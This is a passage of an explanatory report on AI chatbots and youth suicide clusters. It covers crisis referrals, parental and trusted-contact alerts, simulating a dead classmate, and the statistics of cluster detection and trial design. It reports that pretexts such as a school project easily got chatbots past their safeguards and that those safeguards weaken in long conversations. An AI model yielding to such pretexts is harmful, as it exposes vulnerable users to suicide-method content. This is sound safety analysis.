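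The script ended the refusals at the first reply without a recommendation, so a chatbot that would have resumed its recommendations after listening for two messages would count as having given up. Because the script stopped early for some models, the figures for Claude Opus 5.5 come from only about 150 replies, compared with nearly 1,500 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. But Nepal and colleagues also compared five pairs of older and newer versions of the same chatbot, and in every pair the newer version stopped making recommendations after fewer refusals. In OpenAI's two pairs, the number of refusals fell by about half. Six of the 17 models came out during the study, so results like these go out of date within months.

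Nepal and colleagues tested the models through a programming interface, without the instructions and filters that a company may add to its app. The Youth AI Safety Institute tested the ChatGPT app itself, on teenagers' accounts, before and after OpenAI launched a version for teenagers in August 2026. After the launch, ChatGPT failed to offer a crisis resource in response to more than one in four of the messages that child psychiatrists had decided beforehand called for one. This is consistent with the near-perfect first replies that Nepal and colleagues found, because they used explicit statements about suicide, whereas the institute's messages covered 13 mental health conditions. A pupil who says she wants to be with her dead friend is closer to the ambiguous cases that Kelly and colleagues found chatbots handle worst.

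Researchers have also built standard tests that companies can run on each new model. VERA-MH, an open-source test from Spring Health, scores whether a chatbot recognises suicide risk and directs the user to help. Nepal and colleagues cite a 2026 study that validated it with human raters. This kind of validation can show that the scores match people's judgement of a reply, but not that a person who gets a high-scoring reply is any safer. A test that goes no further than checking for a referral would also miss most of the differences in the table.

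### What companies do and what California requires

Saltz and Leibowicz compared the companies' public policies as of February 2026. Most companies offered crisis resources, but they differed on whether the chatbot should keep talking to the user. Google's policy was for Gemini to direct high-risk users to crisis resources without continuing the conversation. Anthropic used software that detects talk of suicide and displays a crisis banner in Claude. OpenAI had ChatGPT offer empathy and calming exercises as well as helplines. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had no public policy on suicide. As far as Saltz and Leibowicz knew, no company passed self-harm cases to the police or connected users directly to a person.

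Saltz and Leibowicz wrote the primer for a workshop that OpenAI hosted and whose participants included Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft. Participants still broadly agreed that companies should do more than test their own chatbots against their own rules. They did not settle some basic questions, including how a chatbot can comfort someone without agreeing that their situation is hopeless.

Since January 2026, California's SB 243 has required companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal ideation to crisis services. ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI adds new safeguards to ChatGPT amid rising mental-health concerns* reports that chatbots that interact with minors must also remind users that they are not talking to a human. All 17 chatbots in the September test referred users to crisis services at the first mention of suicide. Nepal and colleagues note that current laws do not specify what a chatbot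 should do if the user refuses the referral. A referral rule also does little for a user who is grieving but not suicidal.

Several families have gone to court. The parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and that OpenAI intentionally weakened its safeguards beforehand. A mother in Florida has alleged that a chatbot from Character.AI, a companion app, drew her 14-year-old son into an abusive relationship that led to his suicide, according to WZID's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*. Even a ruling that a company was negligent would not mean its chatbot was the only cause of a death. In June 2026, Associated Press' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* reported that several US states had subpoenaed OpenAI in an investigation into users' safety.

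### A helpline or more conversation

The case for sending people to a helpline is that trained staff can do things a chatbot cannot, such as arranging for someone to come. A chatbot is also a risky long-term companion for a suicidal person. Saltz and Leibowicz note that safeguards weaken as conversations get longer, and that remembering past conversations can help a chatbot support the user but can also reinforce harmful beliefs.

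But Nepal and colleagues cite research in which only a minority of people who saw a crisis line while searching for information about suicide called it. People with worse symptoms also tend to be less willing to seek help. Saltz and Leibowicz argue that cutting off a user in crisis could itself be harmful.

A chatbot can recommend a helpline and keep talking, as long as it uses the conversation to help the user reach a person. Gatekeeper training similarly teaches members of the public to ask someone who may be suicidal directly about suicide, persuade them to accept help and connect them to it. When a pupil says she doesn't want to call anyone, the chatbot could ask why. If she hates phone calls, it can suggest texting. If she is afraid of being sent to hospital, it can explain what usually happens on a call, without promising that nobody will ever contact the emergency services. If she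 says no again, it can talk about something else for a while and then return to the subject.

Nobody knows yet whether this would get more people to accept help. Nepal and colleagues say the best way to continue such a conversation is untested, and Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today* lists users who prefer talking to AI among the unsolved problems. The evidence is better for a warm handoff, in which one professional introduces the patient directly to the next. Saltz and Leibowicz cite research in which warm handoffs worked significantly better than electronic referrals for adolescents with depression and anxiety. At the school, a chatbot could come closer to a warm handoff than usual, because it could name the counsellor and help the girl write the first message.

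### Whether the chatbot should tell anyone

NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old American woman who confided her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot before her death, but not to her therapist, parents or best friend. She might not have confided in it either if she had expected it to tell one of them. Saltz and Leibowicz report that many people hide suicidal thoughts because they fear forced hospital treatment.

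OpenAI can alert parents who have linked their account to their teenager's in what its *ChatGPT for Teens* calls "limited high-risk situations", and it limits what the alert reveals. The company's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced a plan to let adult users name a trusted contact.

The Youth AI Safety Institute found the parental alerts unreliable. Its testers opened more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent's account, and wrote as one of four invented teenagers in crisis over suicide, self-harm or an eating disorder. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour and were explicit about the crisis from the first few messages, but none triggered an alert. Testers sent hundreds of messages over several weeks on two other accounts, which produced four alerts in total. One arrived three days after the first message that described a crisis.

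The institute concludes that alerts depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is. OpenAI says instead that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts start working. The company told the Associated Press that most of the testing may have ended before then, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). The article also reports that Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI and other companies it evaluates. When the institute checked, some of its new accounts had been linked for more than three hours and some had not. This weakens the institute's conclusion but does not fully support OpenAI's explanation. Under either explanation, parents who link their accounts on the evening of a death should not count on an alert that night.

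One of the institute's fictional teenagers also lives with an abusive father. If his account is linked to hers, an alert that works as intended could put her in danger. Teenagers should therefore be able to name a second adult, such as an aunt or a teacher, and the company should alert that person instead when a teenager has described abuse at home.

Whatever the company decides about alerts, it should tell users before they confide anything. If a pupil knows that her mother may get an alert when the pupil seems to be in immediate danger, she can decide what to say. If she learns this only when her mother walks into her room, she may never trust a chatbot again, and she will probably tell her friends. The company also needs enough staff to act on what it finds. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group of reviewers who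 could not keep up. Often the best alert will be a message that the pupil writes with the chatbot's help and sends to someone she trusts.

### What tests with one user miss

After a death at a school, many people ask about the same person within hours. Nepal and colleagues ran every conversation as a separate session, with a user who had no age, history or circumstances. The four teenagers in the Youth AI Safety Institute's test had detailed lives but no connection to one another. Neither test included several users mourning the same death, so three problems could go unnoticed.

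Chatbots can also spread rumours about a death. Suppose a chatbot has a 2% chance of including a false detail when a pupil asks about the death. A test that scores each conversation separately would rate it 98% accurate. But if 40 pupils ask, and the errors are independent, there is a 55% chance that at least one of them gets a false detail, and that pupil can send a screenshot to everyone else. If the errors all come from the same mistaken web page, many of the 40 may get the same false detail, which will look true because their answers match.

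A chatbot can also repeat the same idea across many tributes. A tester who asks for one tribute to a boy who died by suicide may see nothing wrong with a line about him having found peace. But if 30 pupils ask for help and 12 get a similar line, the memorial page will describe his death as a release 12 times.

The last is identification with the person who died. A boy who shared the dead pupil's hobbies and troubles may be at more risk than a stranger who types the same words. A chatbot that helps him write about everything they had in common could strengthen his identification with the pupil, even if every sentence it writes is kind. Tests can't detect this effect if the test user has no connection to anyone who has died.

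### Four requests from a classmate

Suppose a fifteen-year-old at the school opens a chatbot on the evening of the second death. The four views differ on how the chatbot should answer the questions she might ask.

| Her request | Follow media guidelines | Adapt to her risk | Do not steer her mood without consent | Let local responders lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it true? | Give confirmed facts in plain words | Check how she is before giving upsetting news | Tell her what is known, even if it upsets her | Give the school's statement |
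| How did it happen? | Leave out the method | Be stricter if she seems distressed | Say openly that it is leaving something out | Direct her to an adult the school has named |
| Help me write a tribute | Write about his life, and do not romanticise his death | Watch for signs that she is writing about herself | Keep her words and her sadness | Mention the school's plans for a memorial |
| I want to be with him | Give a crisis line | Ask about suicide and stay with her | Respond openly, and keep no secret risk score | Get a person she knows to her |

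Under all four views, the chatbot should not guess when she asks whether the news is true. It should tell her what it can confirm and who reported it. If it finds nothing reliable, it should say so without implying that the rumour is false. If it can confirm that the boy has died but not how, it should not call the death a suicide just because she did. It could then ask whether she knew him. People who want answers adapted to risk might delay the news if she sounds fragile, but she will probably hear it from a friend within minutes, and a chatbot that seemed to be hiding it would lose her trust.

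The views differ more when she asks how it happened. The chatbot should leave out the method whether a user seems calm or distressed, and tell her why. Someone who wants to adapt to risk could let it tell a calm, curious user more, but this is a weak plan because a distressed user can sound calm or say that she is asking for a school project, and Kelly and colleagues found that such tricks easily got past chatbots' safeguards. The chatbot can still answer the question she may really be asking, such as whether someone could have stopped him, by explaining that signs are much easier to see afterwards.

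When a student asks for help writing a tribute to a friend who died by suicide, the chatbot should help. It can ask for a memory of him and build on that, which also makes the tribute less like everyone else's. If she has written that he is free now, the chatbot can explain that a struggling classmate might take the line to mean that death is an answer, and suggest a line about missing him instead. If she still prefers her own version, the chatbot need not write that line for her, but it should help with the rest. It shouldn't make her grief sound more cheerful than it is. After the tribute, it can ask how she is doing, but a helpline number in the middle of the text would be out of place.

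If she says she wants to be with him, she may mean that she misses him terribly, or that she is thinking about suicide. Under all four views, the chatbot can respond immediately. It should ask her directly whether she is thinking about suicide and whether she is safe right now. It should not comfort her with the idea of a reunion. If she is in danger, it should urge her to contact emergency services or a crisis line and to go to someone nearby, and suggest that she move away from anything she could use to hurt herself. It should keep talking with her while she does this. If she says she isn't suicidal, it can believe her enough to go on talking about her friend, but it should check again later and suggest someone she could tell.

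### When she asks it to speak as her friend

In her fifth request, which could be the hardest to refuse, she pastes in two years of messages from the boy and asks the chatbot to reply as he would. A language model can imitate his spelling, his jokes and the way he said goodnight, because it predicts text from the examples it has. It has no access to what he thought, so everything it writes about his death is made up.

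One argument for allowing the simulation is that it might let her say goodbye. Many bereaved people talk to the person they have lost, reread old messages or write letters they can never send, and few would call that unhealthy. Someone who opposes steering people's moods without consent could add that she knows it is a machine and asked for it, and that a company should not decide how she mourns.

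Simulating a dead friend is much more dangerous if he died by suicide. The user is likely to ask him why he did it, whether it was her fault, and whether he is all right now. If the chatbot invents a reason in his voice, it breaks the rule against giving a single cause for a suicide, and does so more persuasively than any newspaper could. If it says that he is at peace, it tells her in his voice that death helped. If she then says that she wants to join him, the chatbot must either answer as the dead boy or suddenly drop his voice, which could feel like losing him again.

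The harm could also reach other people. If she shares a screenshot in which the simulated boy blames his girlfriend, a real girl at the school has to live with that accusation. Two friends could create versions of him that give different reasons for his death. His parents may find out that his classmates are talking to an imitation of their son that he never agreed to. Those who want local people to lead would let the family decide whether to allow it, but a family in its first week of grief is in no position to make that decision.

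OpenAI's rules for users under 18 suggest that ChatGPT should refuse to imitate a dead friend. Under these rules, as the Youth AI Safety Institute describes them, ChatGPT should not claim to be conscious or imply that it has personal feelings for these users. A convincing imitation would soon do both. The institute found that ChatGPT still talks like a friend when teenagers treat it like a person, so a written rule may not be enough.

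The chatbot should decline this girl's request this week. It can say gently that it cannot be him and should not invent words for him. It can then offer something close to what she wanted, such as help writing him a letter or collecting the jokes and habits she is afraid of forgetting. It should ask what she most wishes she could say to him, since her answer may show whether she is in danger. It should also suggest sharing the letter with someone else who knew him.

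An adult who asks a chatbot to simulate a parent who died of an illness years ago has a much better claim, and a company could reasonably allow it if the family agrees. The chatbot should still refuse to explain the death, remind the user that it is a simulation, and have an ending agreed in advance. Users' gratitude would be poor evidence that the simulation helps, because someone who finds it comforting at first may be unable to stop using it weeks later.

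## Whether a cluster or a person at risk can be detected in time

Every special measure, from a notice about counselling to a call to a parent, depends on somebody noticing trouble early enough. Noticing a cluster means counting deaths across a population. Identifying a person at risk means judging one individual, usually from what they write. Both tasks are hard because suicide has a low base rate. (A base rate is how common something is in a population before anyone applies a test.)

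### Counting deaths in one county

Suppose a county expects 0.47 youth suicides a month, or between five and six a year. One of the tests that Trinh and colleagues list for a suspected cluster uses the Poisson distribution, which gives the chance of each monthly count if deaths happen independently at a steady average rate. For this county,

chance of three or more deaths = 1 − e^(−0.47) × (1 + 0.47 + 0.47² ÷ 2) = about 1.2%

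The three terms in the last bracket cover months with no deaths, one death and two deaths. An official who watches only this county would see a month with three or more deaths by chance about once in seven years, and might reasonably take it seriously. A company that watches 3,000 counties like it would get about 37 false alarms every month.

A stricter rule would reduce false alarms. If the company waited for four deaths in a month, it would get about four false alarms a month, and if it waited for five, about one every two or three months. But a stricter rule would also delay the warning until more people had died. Even a three-death rule would miss most months of raised risk. If a county's risk tripled, roughly as it did in the Ohio cluster, it would have three or more deaths in only about 17% of months.

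These alarms are false only in that chance could explain the number of deaths. Three young people have still died, and their friends need support. A company could manage to send 37 emails a month asking local officials what they know, but not to change the feeds of 37 counties a month.

### How the scan statistic works

The county test assumes that someone chose the area and period beforehand. An official who chooses them after hearing about the deaths can draw the boundary tightly around those cases, and almost any group of deaths will then look unusual. The scan statistic deals with this by searching every place and period in the same way.

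Software moves a circle across a map and, at each position, tries many sizes of circle and many lengths of time. *Application of Scan Statistics to Detect Suicide Clusters in Australia* describes the resulting window as a cylinder, with the area as its base and the period as its height. For each window, the software compares the number of deaths with the number expected from the population. When a window contains only a small share of all the deaths, its score is roughly

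score = observed × ln(observed ÷ expected) − (observed − expected)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Roberts, Clapperton and colleagues (2024), in *Using Real-Time Coronial Data to Detect Spatiotemporal Suicide Clusters*, ran such scans on deaths in the Australian state of Victoria. One window contained five deaths of people under 25 in two months, where the scan expected 0.131. It scores about 13. Another contained 14 deaths at all ages in five months, where the scan expected 2.825, and it scores only about 11. The smaller group is the more surprising one.

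With so many windows, some will score highly by luck. The software therefore creates 999 maps with deaths placed at random in proportion to population. It searches each one the same way as the real map and keeps the highest score. The score for the five deaths in Victoria ranked eighth among the 1,000, so a map without real clustering would produce a score that high less than 1% of the time.

### Why official figures arrive late

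A scan can't detect a cluster until the data on it are available. Roberts and colleagues report that Australian coroners typically take 12 to 18 months to complete an investigation, and Law and colleagues put the delay at two to three years for some deaths. Shaman and colleagues say US figures on suicidal thoughts, attempts and deaths are usually unavailable until months after an event. They think faster figures would require automatic, compulsory reporting to a central body.

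This delay can be avoided. Victoria's coroners' court adds basic details of a death to a register within 24 to 48 hours of a police report, before the investigation is finished. Recording deaths this quickly sacrifices little accuracy. Coroners later confirmed 93% of the deaths first listed as suspected suicides, and the first listing missed only about 5% of the deaths they eventually ruled suicides.

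To test how useful such a register would be, Roberts and colleagues analysed data from 2015 to mid-2022 as if each month's figures had just come in. They ran 402 scans, each covering two years of deaths. If overlapping results are counted once, the scans found eight groups of deaths across all ages and four among people under 25. They would have detected the group of five young people at the end of its second month, but would not have detected another group, of eight young people, until four months after it had ended.

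Some of the 12 groups may be due to chance. Roberts and colleagues give their threshold as 0.01 but list results up to 0.1. At 0.1, about 40 of the 402 scans would flag something even if deaths never clustered, although successive scans would often flag the same deaths. They accept a loose threshold because a false alarm in their system might only mean that staff read some more files. The same threshold would be reckless if an alarm automatically changed what people saw online.

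Even this register would be too slow for the invented school. It is scanned monthly, while the feed fills with tributes in an afternoon and the head teacher knows about the second death the day it happens. A scan is more useful for deaths that nobody has connected, such as those of pupils at different schools in neighbouring towns. It could prompt an official to ask whether the pupils knew each other, and the official could then warn a company.

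### Faster signals and their costs

Other signals of distress are available sooner than death records. Trinh and colleagues list helpline data, emergency department visits and social media among the sources a local committee might use. In *Suicide and the agent–host–environment triad* (2021), Keyes, Kandula and colleagues argue that search and social media data could supplement the official figures and help to forecast where risk will rise. A chatbot company could add weekly totals of conversations about suicide. But news of a death affects all of these signals, whether or not anyone's risk has changed.

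| Signal | How news distorts it | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|
| Helpline calls | Reports and campaigns publicise the number | Low for regional totals, higher for a small town |
| Searches | Curious people look up the death | People search for things they would tell nobody |
| Social media posts | Tributes contain many of the same words as posts by people in danger | Authors did not write for a surveillance system |
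| Totals from chatbot conversations | Users ask what happened | Software has to analyse private conversations to produce a total |

A chatbot company could reduce the distortion by counting only what users write about themselves, not their questions about the news, but small places would still be difficult to monitor. At the school, about one chatbot user would show explicit signs of suicidal planning in an ordinary week, and chance alone would raise that number to three or more in about one week in ten. And if the company told the school that three pupils had confided in a chatbot, teachers would start guessing who they were. Roberts and colleagues withheld their smallest counts for a similar reason.

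Larger populations avoid both problems. Among a million weekly users, OpenAI's rate of 0.15% gives 1,500 people, and chance would seldom change that number by more than about 80, so a 13% rise, or about 200 people, would stand out. Chatbot totals could therefore help show how long a country's distress lasts after a celebrity's death, but they are a poor way to discover a cluster at a school.

The software's mistakes also affect the totals. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the source of the 0.15% estimate, warns that small differences in measurement can change these figures considerably. If the software wrongly flagged one user in 1,000, those users would make up two-thirds of the 0.15%.

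### Facebook's detection programme

Facebook's programme is the best-documented attempt to identify individuals at risk on a large scale. The company's *Under the hood suicide prevention tools powered by AI* (2018) explains that engineers started with a list of worrying words and phrases, which worked badly because people use the same words to complain about homework. The engineers then trained software on posts that friends and relatives had reported and on reviewers' decisions about those posts.

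The first version broke each post into short runs of words and gave more weight to those that appeared more often in worrying posts. Engineers later added a neural network. Separate software scored the comments, since a friend's asking "Are you OK?" is evidence that a post is serious, and a friend who asks where someone is may fear immediate danger. The system then combined these scores with details such as the time of day and the day of the week. If the result was high enough, the post went to a trained reviewer, who could show the person sources of support or have emergency services check on them.

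Facebook's *Getting Our Community Help in Real Time* (2017) counted over 100 of these checks in a month. Facebook (2018) put the total at over 1,000 by September 2018. Two months later, MPR News' *Facebook increasingly reliant on A.I. to predict suicide risk* (2018) quoted Davis, the head of safety, as saying there had been 3,500 reports in a year, or about ten a day, excluding Europe, where the company had not deployed the system. The last two totals may count different things. Davis took the growth as a sign of how well the technology was working, but a count of checks doesn't measure how many of the people checked were in danger or how many others the software missed. Meta's *Suicide prevention* describes much the same arrangement today, in which software ranks reports by urgency and staff decide whether to call emergency services.

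Such software is trained to recognise posts that alarmed friends and reviewers, not people who went on to attempt suicide, and this limits what it can find. It has less evidence about a lonely boy whose posts get no comments than about a popular one. After a death at a school the opposite problem arises, because dozens of mourners will post about despair, their friends will all ask whether they are OK, and the software would find its strongest signals throughout the year group.

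### Adding the posts of a user's contacts

People often hide suicidal thoughts, so researchers have tried looking beyond what a person writes. *Detecting Early and Implicit Suicidal Ideation via Longitudinal and Information Environment Signals* (Shimgekar, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) studied 1,000 users of Reddit, a site of discussion forums. Half had posted in a forum for people with suicidal thoughts, and half had never taken part in any mental health forum. A language model had to tell the two groups apart. For the first group, it was given only what they had written before their first post in that forum.

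The researchers then added posts by each user's ten most prominent contacts, whom they found by tracing who had commented on whose posts. They report that this improved detection by 15%, which matches the gain over the average accuracy of three models that did not use contacts' posts. The best of those three, which used only the user's own posts, was 86% accurate, compared with 95% for the model that added contacts' posts.

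Much of the gain seems to have come from contacts who had used the suicide forum themselves. Without those contacts, accuracy fell to 89%, only three points higher than with the person's own posts alone. This fits both contagion and assortative relating, and in an ordinary month the signal can help predict risk whichever is right. The difference matters a good deal at a bereaved school, where nearly every pupil's contacts will be posting about suicide, so the signal may distinguish hardly anyone.

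The study's method also predicts whether someone will post in a forum, not whether they will attempt suicide. Some people post there to find support, and doing so may make them safer. On average, users first posted in the forum only a day and a half after their previous post elsewhere, so a warning based on that earlier post would leave little time to help. The method also relies partly on what a user's friends write, and neither the user nor her friends agreed to this.

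### Why most alerts are wrong

Suppose a test flags 80 of every 100 people at risk (80% sensitivity) and clears 95 of every 100 people not at risk (95% specificity). The table shows the results for 100,000 users at two base rates.

| | 0.1% at risk | 4.9% at risk |
|---|---|---|
| People at risk | 100 | 4,900 |
| Correct alerts | 80 | 3,920 |
| False alerts | 4,995 | 4,755 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 1.6% | 45% |

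The test is the same in both columns. In the first column, the test wrongly flags 5% of the people who are not at risk, and there are so many of them that the false alerts far outnumber the correct ones.

The second column does not justify detection during a cluster, because its base rate, the share of Ohio pupils who reported a suicide attempt, covers most of a school year. If those attempts were spread evenly over 35 weeks, about 0.14% of pupils would make one in any given week, and only about 2% of alerts about that week would be right. A company deciding whom to contact tonight therefore could not use the 45%, though a counsellor planning a year's support could.

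The same arithmetic applies to the Reddit study, in which 93% of the model's alerts were correct. Half the users in that sample belonged to the group the model was meant to identify. If only 0.1% did, and the model's error rates stayed the same, about 1% of its alerts would be correct.

Real tests have mostly been less accurate than the imaginary one. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies, most of which used health records. In studies that followed whole groups of patients, the algorithms flagged only 45% of those who later died by suicide, and wrongly flagged 5% of those who did not. For self-harm, they flagged 46% of cases in studies that followed whole groups, but 82% in studies that compared selected patients with selected controls, as the Reddit study did with its users. The study design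 probably explains some of that difference, which is a reason to distrust impressive results from hand-picked samples.

Spittal and colleagues also calculated how an algorithm at the better end of their range would perform in different populations. In the general population, about 0.1% of its alerts would correctly predict a suicide over a year. Among people who had left hospital after self-harm, 17% would. They conclude that such algorithms are too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets treatment. Only three of the 53 studies had a low risk of bias, so actual performance may be worse.

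A lower threshold for flagging content catches more people in danger but also flags more people who are not. A company can adjust this tradeoff but can't eliminate it. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* explains that ChatGPT sometimes failed to block content because its software underestimated how serious the content was, and that the company was adjusting the thresholds.

### What an alert should be allowed to do

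How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what happens to the person who receives one.

| Response | What a false alarm costs | Acceptable if 2% of alerts are right? |
|---|---|---|
| Show a local service beside a post | Almost nothing | Yes |
| Have the chatbot ask how the user is | A slightly awkward moment | Yes |
| Move friends' tributes down a feed | A mourner loses contact with other mourners | No |
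| Alert the user's parents | A frightening evening, or danger in an abusive home | No |
| Send the police | Fear, and possibly forced treatment or violence | No |

False alarms matter so little for the mildest measures that detection is hardly necessary. If a company is willing to show a counselling notice to 4,995 people who do not need it to reach 80 who do, it could show the notice to everyone in the area. That would also reach the 20 people the test missed, without anyone having to score pupils' moods. This is a serious problem for RankAid and similar proposals, which rely on an accurate estimate of vulnerability to justify treating one pupil's feed differently from another's.

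Calling the police or a parent needs much stronger evidence, which a second check can help provide. If a reviewer were as accurate as the imaginary test and made independent mistakes, the 5,075 alerts in the first column would shrink to about 314, of which 64 (20%) would be right. That is still too low for sending police to someone's door, and 36 of the 100 people at risk would now go without help. A reviewer who reads the same post as the software will also tend to make the same mistakes. A chatbot can get fresh evidence by asking the user directly whether she is thinking about suicide. If she says she intends to act tonight, an urgent response is much easier to defend because it no longer relies on a prediction from faint signals.

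Since May 2026, ChatGPT has had an alert that takes some of these lessons into account. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) says an adult user can nominate another adult, who has to accept. If software detects a serious concern about self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person and suggests ways she could start the conversation herself. Trained staff then review the case, which OpenAI aims to do in under an hour, and any message they send leaves out what the user wrote. A false alarm leads to an unnecessary call from someone she chose. Meta's alerts to parents go to someone the teenager may not have chosen to confide in, so they need a higher standard of evidence.

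Spittal and colleagues recommend that hospitals stop sorting patients who have self-harmed into high and low risk, and instead assess each patient's needs and offer all of them follow-up care. The school's counsellor could likewise offer to see every close friend of the two pupils, including those whose posts would never have triggered an alert.

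## How to test whether a measure saves lives

A company that changes its feed or chatbot after a suicide needs a comparison group, because well-meant help can do harm. *Effect of Offering Care Management or Online Dialectical Behavior Therapy Skills Training* (2022) describes a trial with 18,882 American outpatients who had frequent suicidal thoughts. Researchers offered one group online training in skills such as mindfulness and paced breathing. Over the next 18 months, 3.9% of that group harmed themselves, compared with 3.3% of patients who had only their usual care, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Without the usual-care group, the researchers would have seen only that 96% of the patients offered training had no recorded self-harm, and might have called the programme a success.

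### How many people a trial needs

Suicide deaths are the right outcome to track because the measures exist to prevent them, and because a company can't redefine a death the way it can redefine a "harmful post". But suicide is rare, which makes deaths hard to use as an outcome.

The United States has about 14 suicides per 100,000 people a year. *Changes in Suicide Rates in the United States From 2022 to 2023* (Garnett and Zehner, 2025) gives a rate of 14.1 for 2023, and KFF's *Suicide Deaths* gives 13.7 for 2024. Both rates are adjusted for age so that years can be compared. A trial counts actual deaths, without this adjustment. The 48,824 suicides in 2024 reported in CDC's *Emergency Department Visits for Suspected Suicide Attempts* are about 14.4 per 100,000 people.

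Suppose suicides rise by 13% after a celebrity's death, as in the pooled estimate, and stay that high for two months. One group of people has the ordinary feed. The other has a measure that prevents the whole rise. Then

deaths needed in each group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ (ln 1.13)² = 15.68 ÷ 0.0149 = about 1,050

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. The 2 is there because luck affects the count in both groups. Next,

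suicides per person in two months = 14 ÷ 100,000 ÷ 6 = 0.0000233

people needed in each group = 1,050 ÷ 0.0000233 = about 45 million

If a measure only halves the rise, one group is at 1.13 times the usual rate and the other at 1.065, a ratio of 1.061. Using that ratio instead of 1.13 gives about 4,470 deaths, or 190 million people, in each group. The totals for both trials treat 14 as the average rate across the two groups. If 14 is the rate before the rise, the first trial needs about 42 million people per group and the second about 175 million. At the actual 2024 rate, the second trial would need almost exactly the whole population of the United States, split in half.

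| What the trial tries to detect | Deaths in each group | People in each group |
|---|---|---|
| A measure that prevents a two-month rise of 13% | 1,050 | 45 million |
| A measure that halves it | 4,470 | 190 million |
| A measure that prevents a 13% rise lasting four weeks, counting deaths for four weeks | 1,050 | 98 million |
| The same measure, counting deaths for two months | 4,670 | 200 million |

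The last two rows matter because the studies of celebrity suicides typically covered four weeks. If the rise in suicides ends then, counting deaths for another month mostly adds noise to a trial.

Restricting the trial to young people makes it harder. Jaycox and colleagues give a suicide rate of 11.0 per 100,000 at ages 10 to 24, so even the first trial would need 57 million people of that age in each group. The United States has far fewer than 115 million people in that age range.

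A trial in bereaved schools would need too many schools to be feasible. Suppose two deaths triple the other pupils' risk for two months, and a measure halves that raised risk. An effect that large could be detected with 33 deaths in each group. But at the usual Australian youth rate, each group would need about 1,400 bereaved schools of 900 pupils to reach that number.

### Designs that remain possible

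| Design | Main source of bias | What happens when people talk across regions |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment by region | With few regions, luck can make the groups unequal | Both groups get part of the measure, so its effect looks smaller |
| Staggered introduction | Other changes over the same months | Regions still waiting start to benefit early |
| Interrupted time series | A wrong forecast of what would have happened anyway | Any region or country used for comparison may see the same posts |
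| Pooling many events | Leaving out events or companies with unwelcome results | The same dilution happens at every event, however many there are |

To assign the measure by region, software would randomly choose which regions get it as soon as a famous person dies. The calculations above assume that deaths vary only by chance, but regions also differ because of things like factory closures. If such things move each region's suicide rate by about 5% from its usual level, a trial with 25 regions in each group would need about 80% more deaths than those calculations give to detect a measure that halves the rise. With ten regions in each group, no number of deaths would give the trial 80% power.

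Leaks between regions also increase the number of people a trial needs. Suppose a fifth of people in the regions with the measure still see what it hides, because friends elsewhere send it to them, and a fifth of people in the other regions benefit from the measure. The difference between the groups then shrinks to 60% of the true effect, and the trial needs 2.8 times as many people. There would be less leakage between regions where people speak different languages than between neighbouring counties.

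A default that runs all year is much easier to test, because the company can assign individual users to different versions and wait. TikTok ran this kind of test on a safer feed, leaving about 15 million Americans on the old one. If the test had lasted a full year and those users had died by suicide at the national rate, it could have detected a difference in suicide rates as small as 6% or 7% between the two feeds. An outside body would have had to count the deaths by matching accounts to death records under strict privacy rules.

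In a staggered introduction, every region eventually receives the measure, in a random order. *Effect of the LifeSpan suicide prevention model on self-harm and suicide* (Shand, Torok and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of this kind, which tested a programme of nine prevention strategies at four Australian sites with just over a million residents. Hospital visits for self-harm fell by 13.8% during the two years of the programme and hardly changed in the rest of the state. The researchers had planned the trial's size around self-harm. Suicides fell by 6%, but the margin of error ran from a 26% fall to an 18% rise, so the trial does not establish whether the programme saved lives.

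Even the self-harm result should be interpreted cautiously. One site started late, so two of the four started together, which made it harder to separate the programme's effect from other changes at the time. Visits were also already 11% below the earlier trend during the planning months, before the programme began. Planning itself may have helped, or something else may have changed at those sites.

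Researchers can also introduce a measure area by area but ignore the order in their analysis. Dutch mental health services introduced a programme this way in Noord-Brabant, a province of 2.5 million people, and suicides fell by 17.8%. *Efficacy of a regional systems intervention for suicide prevention (SUPREMOCOL) in Noord-Brabant* (Van Der Feltz-Cornelis, Elfeddali and colleagues, 2023) compared the whole province before and after, without using the order in which the areas started. A company could stagger the start of a crisis protocol county by county over two years. A staggered start would not work for a single celebrity's death, because the rise in suicides would be over before the second county started.

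When a measure starts everywhere at once, the remaining option is an interrupted time series, in which researchers forecast deaths from earlier years and compare the forecast with what happened. AJMC's *988 Lifeline Launch Linked to 11% Drop in Youth Suicide Deaths* (2026) reports such a study, by Patel, Liu and Jena, of the American crisis line. Between the launch of the 988 number in July 2022 and the end of 2024, 35,529 people aged 15 to 34 died by suicide, compared with a forecast of 39,901.

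Patel and colleagues checked this in several ways. The fall was larger in the ten states where answered calls rose most (18.2%) than in the ten where they rose least (10.6%), and it was smaller among people over 65. Cancer deaths did not change significantly, and England had no similar fall in youth suicides. Shastri (2026), in *988 hotline linked to thousands fewer youth suicide deaths since launch*, notes that the researchers cannot be certain that 988 was the sole cause. Even in the ten states where calls rose least, by only 24%, deaths fell by more than a tenth, so much of the fall may have had other causes. The forecast may also have been too high, since Garnett and Zehner show that the national rate rose until 2018 and then levelled off.

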